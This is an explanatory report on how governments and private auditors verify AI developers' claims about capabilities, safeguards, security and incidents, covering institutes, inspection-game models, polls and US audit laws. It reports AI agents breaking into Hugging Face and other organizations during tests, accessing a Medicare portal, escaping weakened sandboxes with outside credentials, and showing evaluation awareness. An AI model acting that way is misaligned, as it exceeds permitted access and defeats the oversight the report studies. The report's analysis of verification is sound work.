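# Public institutions for verifying AI developers' claims, and government access agreements with AI companies

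## What do AI developers claim about their systems, and what does it mean to verify a claim?

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish claims about what their models can do, how well the models are guarded against misuse and how carefully they were tested. Governments, customers and investors act on these claims, mostly without being able to check them. Since November 2023, several states have founded institutes that test models, often under access agreements, which are written arrangements that give a government body access to a developer's models, documents or staff. A state-funded body that checks developers' claims is a public verifier. The companies still do much of the testing in-house, according to a November 2026 Business Standard article, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal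 safety evaluations*.

A model consists mainly of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Developers add safeguards, which are training, filters and monitoring intended to stop the model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. Most also publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Developers test a model before releasing it, which is called pre-deployment testing, and report the results in a system card, which also describes the model's capabilities and safeguards.

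### Five kinds of claim

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) is a typical recent example. Its summary contains claims about capability, safeguards and process. Developers also make claims about security and incidents, but other documents give better examples of those.

A capability claim states what a model can do or, more often in matters of safety, what it cannot do. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, a level it labels CB-1, but not novel ones, which would be CB-2. It also sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. A single success by a tester would refute a claim that a model cannot do something. Failed attempts support the claim only to the extent that the testers tried hard, with good tools, skilled users and a version of the model that does not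 refuse. Anthropic has such a version. For one test in the card, which simulated a covert influence campaign, it used a variant with reduced safety training. An outsider who has only the released product often cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it.

A developer making a claim of this kind also needs to state what result would make it false. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to keep a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below CB-2, but asked what higher score would have put it above that threshold. Without an answer, further testing can do little to settle whether the model belongs below it.

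Safeguard claims concern what happens when someone tries to misuse the model. Anthropic states that the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 are about as robust as those on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a technique for getting around safeguards). Determined attacks by skilled people and records of misuse that got through would both help test these claims. Outsiders can attack the public product, but the developer has the usage logs and knows its filter settings.

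Counts of blocked requests are weak evidence of how well a safeguard works. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop could come from a more accurate filter or a laxer one. To tell which, someone would have to run the same requests, with the harmful ones labeled, through both filters.

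Verifying a safeguard claim also requires knowing which product it covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that keep it from certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a finding about Fable's filters does not apply to Mythos. Developers can also revise a claim after publishing it. Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication, and noted in the changelog that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

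A process claim describes what the developer did, including which tests it ran, on which version, when and with whose help. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic states that external testing agreed with its own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. The developer holds nearly all the evidence for such a statement, which consists of dated test logs, transcripts and correspondence with the testers, though outside testers can confirm their own part. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has done so here. Its *Featured Research* page has an entry for Opus 5.5 with the same date as the card, which is decent evidence that METR examined the model. It is much harder to find out whether a company ran other tests and did not report them.

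Security claims are the hardest for outsiders to check. The card refers readers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the company's overall view of the risk from a misbehaving model. The report lists the security of model weights among the company's blocking measures, along with sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed computing environment. The lack of a known stolen copy is weak evidence that the weights are safe, since a competent thief would keep the theft secret. Attempted break-ins by hired experts, access logs and an inspection of the servers would show whether they are. The developer and its cloud providers hold this evidence, and outsiders cannot get it by testing the model through its public interface.

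Anthropic has tested how often its models escape a deliberately weakened sandbox. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. These figures do not measure the strength of the sandboxes in which Anthropic trains its models.

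An incident claim is a developer's account of something that went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. The agents' transcripts and OpenAI's server logs would show what they did and why. Unusually, the developer did not hold all the evidence, because Hugging Face had its own records. On August 26, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behavior and reasoning. When an incident stays inside the developer's company, there is no second set of records, and outsiders may not know there is an account to check.

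### Verification, evaluation and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the definitions in common use. Verification means finding out whether a specific claim, commitment or stated figure is true, such as the amount of computing power a developer says it used in training. An evaluation measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. The paper's definition of evaluation also covers the organizations that operate the systems. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's systems, records and practices by a qualified outsider, who reports how accurate the company's claims are or how far it meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance to distinguish audits by depth.

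Verification starts from a published claim, whereas an evaluation can start from curiosity about a model. The claim's wording determines what counts as evidence. In the Opus 5.5 card, for example, Anthropic states that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of its development work. METR was inside the company at the time, from August 12 to October 29, with access to internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The part due to AI is therefore somewhat less than a doubling on the central estimate, but more than a doubling at the upper end of the range.

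So the claim was neither confirmed nor refuted, and METR's estimate in any case included newer models than the card did. Outsiders also cannot rework the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

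The threshold in Anthropic's safety framework applies where the company "observes or expects" a given acceleration. In November, thezvi reports, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A verifier who had checked only the September sentence about what internal measures showed would have missed the "expects" part of the rule, which the company later applied.

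Reviewers sometimes find that a developer has not made its case. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still have been right. Among other faults, METR thought that a survey of model use offered little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The reviewers needed more than the published text to reach this judgment. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

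A well-run evaluation can also leave a claim unverified because it tested the wrong thing. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR tested a model called Model 3 Early and thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research at the company. Anthropic released a different model; according to thezvi, METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the final one. METR's result carries over if the final version is weaker at everything that matters for the claim, but that premise comes from Anthropic itself. Tests of an early version's safeguards are even weaker evidence about the final version, because later training can make a model more or less likely to refuse. To check whether results carry over, someone with access to both versions would have to run the same tests on each.

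Testing the right version does not always help, because a model may behave differently when tested. Help Net Security reports that, among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often produced statements that they might be in a test, and that Anthropic concedes this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. When a model shows signs of recognizing a test, which is called evaluation awareness, the test can accurately record what the model does at that moment, but the developer's claim is about what it does the rest of the time.

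A verified claim does not stay verified for long, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer apply.

### The public institutes

Governments took up this work in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that AI companies should not "mark their own homework". His government launched the AI Safety Institute on November 2, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Britain formed that April. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to signal a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It has belonged to the Office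 for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026.

The United States founded an AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of the same name still lists some of the center's work under the older initials, including an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

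Other governments followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 a group of them agreed to link their institutes in a network. Since December 2025 the network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with UK AISI as coordinator.

| State or union | Body | Start |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 |
| United States | CAISSI, formerly CAISI | November 2023 |
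| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024, from a center of 2022 |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 (announcement) |
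| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announcement) |

Unlike the British and American bodies, the EU's AI Office also enforces a law. The official descriptions of the other two hardly mention verification. NIST gives CAISI six tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessments of foreign systems. None of the six is to check what a developer has published about its own model. UK AISI's stated aim is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Both bodies mainly evaluate models, and their results verify a developer's claim only when someone compares the two. Sometimes the developer provides the material for that comparison. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reported UK AISI's cyber tests alongside its own.

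## Why not rely on the developers' own word?

In polls from 2025 and 2026, most American adults and about half of British adults said they had little trust in technology companies, either on AI or in general. Their distrust is a political reason to want outside checks, but it is not evidence that developers make false claims. People who have never read a system card can misjudge whether a company is honest. Whether developers deserve trust depends on what they gain from a false claim, how likely someone is to expose it, and how they have behaved so far.

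### Trust in companies and in governments

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, while 59% answered "not too much" or "none", the same share as in August 2024.

Distrust was higher in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30 after warnings about rogue AI agents. In that poll, 74% had "not so much" trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac asked about leaders rather than companies and offered different answer choices, so the 15-point difference from February doesn't measure a fall in trust. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys on AI and found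 that the wording affected the results, especially when people could choose a middle answer, but that all five found more negative views of AI than positive ones.

The best source on how public trust has changed is a yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27%. The question covers all businesses, so a respondent may have been thinking of a bank's chatbot rather than an AI developer such as OpenAI.

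The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI regulation, polled 1,928 adults in Britain in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an opinion piece by one of the institute's directors, reports that 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. The question was not specific to AI.

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found less distrust than Pew did. In advanced economies, 64% of people had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests, compared with 84% in emerging economies. Much of the contrast with Pew comes from the "moderate" answers, since only 30% of people in advanced economies had high confidence. Morning Consult, a commercial pollster, found in its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) that nearly all the distrust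 was in English-speaking developed countries. However, the report tracks trust in brands such as ChatGPT, and someone can trust a product to answer questions well without believing the company's safety claims.

| Survey | Country, date and sample | Wording | Little or no trust in companies | Little or no trust in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US, February 17–23, 2026; 5,119 adults | Companies "to develop and use" AI "responsibly"; government "to regulate the use of" AI "effectively" | 59% | 67% |
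| Quinnipiac University Poll | US, published September 30, 2026; adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% | – |
| Gallup | US, May 5–12, 2025; 3,007 adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 69% | – |
| Parker | UK, late 2025; 1,928 adults | Large technology companies "to act in the public interest" | 51% | 59% (see below) |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025; over 48,000 people | Confidence "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public" | 36% (advanced economies) | 42% (advanced economies) |

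Public trust in governments is no higher. Americans have less confidence in their government to regulate AI than in companies to develop it responsibly, and the share with little or no confidence in the government has grown from 62% in 2024 to 67%. The British figure of 59% warrants some caution because it comes from a paragraph that the reposting site seems to have added to *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a repost of the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release. Parker's article reports more specifically that 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. The Melbourne and KPMG question is a poor guide here because it concerns governments developing and using AI rather than overseeing it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), trust in one's own government to regulate AI is highest in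 Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe.

### When does a false claim pay?

A developer can profit from an untrue claim. If a model looks safe, the company can sell it sooner, and customers and investors may prefer it to a rival's. Readers of a system card have little chance of catching the falsehood. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give a test's precise conditions or show whether someone softened or withheld bad results. They think outsiders are right to be skeptical when companies check themselves, given how self-checking has gone in other industries, such as accounting.

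Game theorists model such situations as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Suppose a false claim brings the developer a gain G, which it keeps even if the claim is exposed. If exposure has probability p and causes the developer a loss L, its expected profit from the false claim is G − pL. The developer therefore expects to lose from the claim when p is greater than G/L.

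Suppose, with invented figures, that a false claim gains a developer 100 and exposure loses it 400. The developer can expect a net loss only if the chance of exposure is above 25%. At 10%, it can expect to gain 60 (100 − 40), and at 40% it can expect to lose 60 (100 − 160). If exposure lost it only 80, the false claim would be profitable even if exposure were certain. A verifier can raise the chance of exposure, but the size of the loss depends mostly on customers, courts and regulators. If none of them reacts to a bad finding, more checking will not deter anyone.

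Exposure deters more if a verifier exposes the claim before the model goes on sale, because the developer then loses the gain as well. Its expected profit becomes (1 − p)G − pL, and the break-even chance of exposure falls to G/(G + L), or 20% with the same figures. This is one argument for pre-deployment testing.

The verifier also has to decide how often to check, since checking costs money. Suppose a check costs 10 and always detects a false claim, and each detection is worth 200 to the verifier. If developers never lied, the verifier would do better to stop checking, and then developers would gain by lying again. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when the verifier checks 25% of claims and 5% of claims are false. At that rate of lying, a check is worth 5% of 200 on average, or 10, which equals its cost.

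Doubling the developer's loss to 800 would halve the share of claims checked, to 12.5%, but 5% of claims would still be false, because the verifier would respond to the larger penalty by checking less to save money. The verifier does better to commit in advance to checking slightly more than 25% of claims, whatever it expects to find, because the developer can then expect to lose by lying. A rule that every major model must be tested is such a commitment, provided the tests are good enough. If a check detects only half of all false claims, the verifier has to check more than half of all claims to get the same deterrent.

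The model assumes that the developer knows whether its claim is true, but real companies also make honest mistakes, which penalties do little to deter and checks can find. It ignores the possibility that a developer will word a claim so loosely that no result would refute it, or say nothing about an incident. It also leaves out false alarms, in which a verifier wrongly contradicts an honest company. It treats the company as a single person, although an executive who benefits from a launch may have left by the time the truth comes out. Finally, it counts only the developer's losses. If a false claim about safeguards leads to a serious attack, most of the harm falls on other people, and exposure comes too late to help them.

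### Three cases from 2026

The inspection game is about false statements, so it only partly fits three cases from 2026, which involve delay and a changed promise.

OpenAI was late in notifying Australia that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A developer can leave a government uninformed without making a false claim, just by delaying its report. Until then, the government can respond only if its own staff notice the access. A verifier also has no claim to check, unless the developer has a duty to report such events by a deadline. An outsider could then use a few dated records to establish whether a report was late.

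On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during its own misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These dates do not show when Anthropic found out. If it learned of the breaches in July, it took months to notice them but reported them quickly. If it knew in April, it kept quiet for about three months, which is much worse. A verifier would need the test logs and the company's internal messages to tell which happened. Either way, people who relied on Anthropic's public statements that spring had an incomplete picture of how safely it ran its tests.

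In the third case, from February, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic made the change in a published policy, so a verifier would have had nothing to expose, and the company may well have meant the pledge when it made it. But a government that had counted on the pledge could no longer do so. Holding a company to a promise takes a contract or a law, because a verifier can only find out whether the company is keeping it.

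These cases suggest that a developer's statements can be incomplete or out of date when someone needs to act on them, which is reason enough for a careful outsider to want them checked. The cases are weak evidence that developers lie.

### Reputation, liability and whistleblowers

Developers can fairly reply that they disclosed several of these failures themselves. Anthropic announced its own test breaches, which a company determined to hide every embarrassment would not have done. Still, outsiders can learn little from disclosed failures about how many remain undisclosed. Developers also sometimes have little choice but to disclose. Hugging Face had its own records of the July break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by staying silent.

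Reputation is part of the loss L in the game. In *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, Martin Whittaker, chief executive of the research group Just Capital, says that developers and their business customers increasingly see public trust as the key to success. If so, a company caught in a lie could lose a lot of money. Pew's figures give some reason to doubt this, at least for ordinary consumers. In August 2024, 33% of American adults said they had ever used an AI chatbot. By February 2026, 49% said they used one, while confidence in the companies had not improved. People evidently use products from companies they distrust. But general distrust is different from discovering a particular lie, and a hospital or a bank may react more strongly than someone who wants help with an email.

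Legal liability can make the loss larger, because companies that mislead investors risk lawsuits and penalties. This may be why statements to investors tend to be more careful than marketing. Anthropic stated in its November filing for its share sale that it had met its own threshold for accelerating AI research, which is consistent with this explanation. But the company also had newer models and more data by then, so the filing does not show that liability was the reason.

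Liability has limits as a check on safety claims. A court usually acts after the harm, and someone has to prove what the company knew. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability for the largest possible disaster deters it no more than the threat of liability that would just bankrupt it. Insurers could help, since they have a reason to inspect what they cover. But Parker writes that major insurers want to exclude AI risks from corporate policies because the legal position is so unclear. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions.

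Whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure, by an amount that depends on how many people know. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each employee who knows a claim is false has a 2% chance of speaking out, independently of the others. With 20 such employees, the chance that at least one speaks out is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, which is above the 25% needed in the earlier example. With five, it is under 10%. So whistleblowers are a decent safeguard when a whole department knows about a falsehood, but a poor one when only a few managers do. They also risk their jobs, and outsiders may be unable to judge whether they are right.

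A verifier is still useful because customers and courts cannot punish a lie until somebody finds it. A verifier with inside access helps most where few employees know the truth and the evidence never leaves the company. It depends on customers and courts to punish the lies it finds.

### Would a public verifier raise trust?

Large majorities say they want independent checks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 82% of the British adults in Parker's poll supported mandatory safety testing. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing with such proposals, and their answers don't show whether they would think differently of a developer that passed a check.

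The University of Melbourne and KPMG came closer to that question by asking what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party would do so for 74%, the lowest share for any of the eight measures listed. The right to opt out of having one's data used got 86%, and laws or policies on responsible use got 84%. British respondents also favored rules. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

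The Melbourne and KPMG researchers also built a statistical model of trust in AI. Its strongest predictor was a combined measure of belief that current safeguards are adequate and confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI. The data come from one round of questions, so they don't establish that better safeguards would produce more trust. People who already like AI may simply think well of everyone involved with it.

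A state-funded verifier also faces the problem that many people distrust the state. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. (Respondents could evidently choose more than one.) The public might see a government institute staffed by scientists as independent experts or as the government. Party politics probably matters too. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Trust in a government verifier might shift in the same way when the presidency changes hands.

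Few people may know that the verifier exists. In Australia, only 9% of respondents had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan, according to Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026). After the pollsters described these initiatives, most respondents thought they could be effective. The report, which is campaign material, comes closer than the other surveys to testing a public verifier's effect on trust. It is still not a close test, because expecting an institute to be effective is different from trusting a developer that the institute has checked.

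Researchers could learn more from an experiment that showed the same safety claim to randomly chosen groups. They could tell one group that the developer had checked the claim, another that a private auditor had, and another that a government institute had. Developers usually pay private auditors, which might lower trust. Another group should hear that the institute had found the claim false. If hearing the institute's name raised trust regardless of what it had found, the institute would be giving developers credibility they had not earned. None of the surveys above included such a comparison.

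Whether more trust would be justified depends on how often the verifier approves false claims. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 80% of developers' claims are true and that a verifier approves 95% of the true ones. If it also approves 60% of the false ones, an approved claim has about an 86% chance of being true, hardly better than the 80% before the check. If it approves only 10% of the false ones, the chance is about 97%. The public would see the same official approval in both cases.

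Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Only the highest would rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. For now, a developer could mislead even a competent verifier into approving a claim.

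## Who should do the checking: a government body, private auditors or both?

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure and track AI systems themselves, two years before Britain and the United States founded their institutes. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer. They argued that a government with its own monitoring staff would get results suited to the policy decisions it had to make, train officials who understood the technology, and depend less on outsiders. It could still pay universities or companies for work that needed deeper expertise, provided that it set the goals and kept the data and the main tools. They predicted that if governments did nothing, industry would fund monitoring schemes that served its own commercial interests.

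Whittlestone and Clark proposed something narrower than public verification. They wanted governments to examine products that any customer could buy, and they explicitly ruled out special access to companies' internal information. Such testing can still be useful. In one of their examples, NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems in 2019 and found that accuracy differed markedly between demographic groups. A government can test a released AI model in much the same way. But someone has to go inside the company to check claims about process and security, though that person need not be a civil servant.

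### The case for a state body

Government testers have an advantage when a test depends on classified knowledge. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is classified. A private tester with only published literature may see that a model's answer is correct without seeing that it solves one of the hard steps. Brundage and colleagues observe that government institutes often specialize in risks that match their national security expertise. The advantage is large for weapons and state-backed hacking, and close to zero for checking whether a company followed its own testing procedure. Governments can give security clearances to private contractors, so secrecy alone doesn't require officials to do the testing.

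A state body also doesn't depend on fees from the companies it checks, but this removes only one of the two ways a developer can put pressure on a tester. The other is control over access. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside assessors may avoid unwelcome findings because they need the developer's cooperation to see the next model. A public institute that works under a voluntary agreement is in the same position.

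Legislators can hold a public institute accountable by summoning its head to ask why it approved a model, whereas a private auditor answers mainly to its client and its owners. But legislators can't do much to scrutinize a test without seeing its results. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on government assessments as uncommon and limited, though they single out UK AISI for sharing a relatively large amount.

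The remaining argument for a government body is that officials can act on what they learn. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that officials need to know about dangerous capabilities before a developer has built them into a finished system. Otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing it existed. The paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for whistleblower protection. Unlike a private auditor, an official who receives such a report can warn other agencies or, where the law allows it, stop a release.

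This is a strong argument for getting the information to the state, but a weaker one for having the state run the tests, since officials could act just as well on a private auditor's report if they received it in time and had reason to believe it. But they would need some expertise of their own to tell a good report from a bad one, so Whittlestone and Clark's point about training officials still applies.

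### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations, both commercial and nonprofit, to do most of the auditing. They argue that AI systems change quickly, that auditing them takes specialized skills and long access to confidential material, and that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough people who can do this work.

The paper's own figures give this argument mixed support. It estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most capable models. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, has 15 to 20. UK AISI reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. So the largest specialized tester the paper lists is a government body, and at least one government has been able to hire. The American center has far fewer resources, which fits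 the argument better. Neither sector may have enough people. The audits in the paper would cover a company's management, computing hardware and internal use of AI as well as its models, and a hundred technical staff would probably be too few if every large developer needed such an audit each year.

They also argue that leaving all the auditing to governments would concentrate too much power. Governments already regulate AI, enforce the rules and direct national security policy. If they also did all the auditing, a single institution would decide what the rules were, whether a company had kept them and what to do if it hadn't. A government could use that position to punish a company it disliked or to go easy on one whose models its armed forces use. With private auditors, a single mistake or abuse is less likely to affect the whole system. This assumes that there are several auditors and that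 they really differ. If two firms did nearly all the work, as could easily happen in such a small field, much of the benefit would disappear.

Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors who work with several developers to compare them and pass on good practices. A public institute that tests several companies' models can do the same, so this benefit doesn't help to choose between the two.

Some of the paper's authors have a stake in the answer, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate models and could expect more work under the proposal. That is no reason to reject their arguments, and they also call for state oversight that auditors might find inconvenient. They consider a purely private system inadequate and think the state should accredit or supervise auditors, set minimum requirements for their competence and independence, and punish negligent or misleading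 audits. Without this, they expect auditing to decay into "compliance theater".

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which claims need checking. A state body is the better choice for checking a claim that a model can't help with a weapon, because classified knowledge matters a lot and a small expert team may be enough. Checking a claim that a company follows its own safety framework takes many hours of reading records and interviewing staff. Little of that work needs classified knowledge, so private auditors can do it if someone oversees them to make sure they report honestly.

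### The American versions of a mixed system

In a mixed system, private auditors examine the developers and the state supervises the auditors. Several American arrangements from 2026 contain parts of one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, requires some AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that Illinois is the first state to mandate such audits. The act applies to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with a section of the act that requires it, among other things, to follow its published safety framework and not to make materially false or misleading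 statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The audit therefore partly serves to verify the developer's claims, though the act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI together in September, according to CIO Dive. One creates a register of AI auditors, and the other lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the second law, describes it as a voluntary framework. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

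The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

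| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No, but the signatories have promised outside assessments |
| Who licenses the auditors? | Nobody | A state agency | Nobody |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | Usually the developer | Presumably the developer |
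| Who receives the findings? | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| What can follow a bad report? | Fines, if the developer broke the act | Use as evidence in a lawsuit | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

Two federal legislators, one from each party, have put their names to a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) cites it as an example of independent audits being considered outside Illinois. A federal law could replace much of the Illinois scheme, because the Illinois act lets developers comply with a federal law instead if the state finds that the federal requirements, including those on audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter.

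### Who licenses the auditors?

Licensing auditors is useful mainly because the state can take the license away. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. It would be modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

California comes closest to this, with two tiers of auditors. Under the registration law, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits must register with the state from January 1, 2029. Covered audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can strike an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The other law, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates the upper tier.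 By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise in AI risks, and procedures for suspending them over false statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity, among other grounds.

The registration law became weaker as it went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The legislature's summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to audit it leniently, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in either direction between auditors and developers.

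The Illinois act requires audits but does not license auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", access to people with technical expertise in AI safety, and no financial interest in the developer. The developer initially decides whether a candidate qualifies. Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, but standards for auditing AI developers are still at an early stage. California licenses auditors but does not require anyone to hire them.

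### Who chooses and pays?

Illinois and California let a developer pay its auditor but forbid any fee that depends on the result. This prevents the most direct kind of bribe, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

An auditor paid by the companies it checks has more reason to hide a client's problems if it has few other clients. Suppose, with invented figures, that each client is worth $10 million to an auditor over the coming years and is 50% likely to leave after a bad report. Reporting a problem then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the auditor hides the problem, there is a 10% chance that a supervisor will find out and revoke its license, and it will lose all its clients. Hiding the problem therefore costs an auditor with three clients $3 million on average, which is less than reporting it would, but costs an auditor with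 eight clients $8 million. Only a few companies are large enough to need these audits, so an auditor that specializes in them will probably have few clients. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about accounting, where auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients missed or tolerated major frauds.

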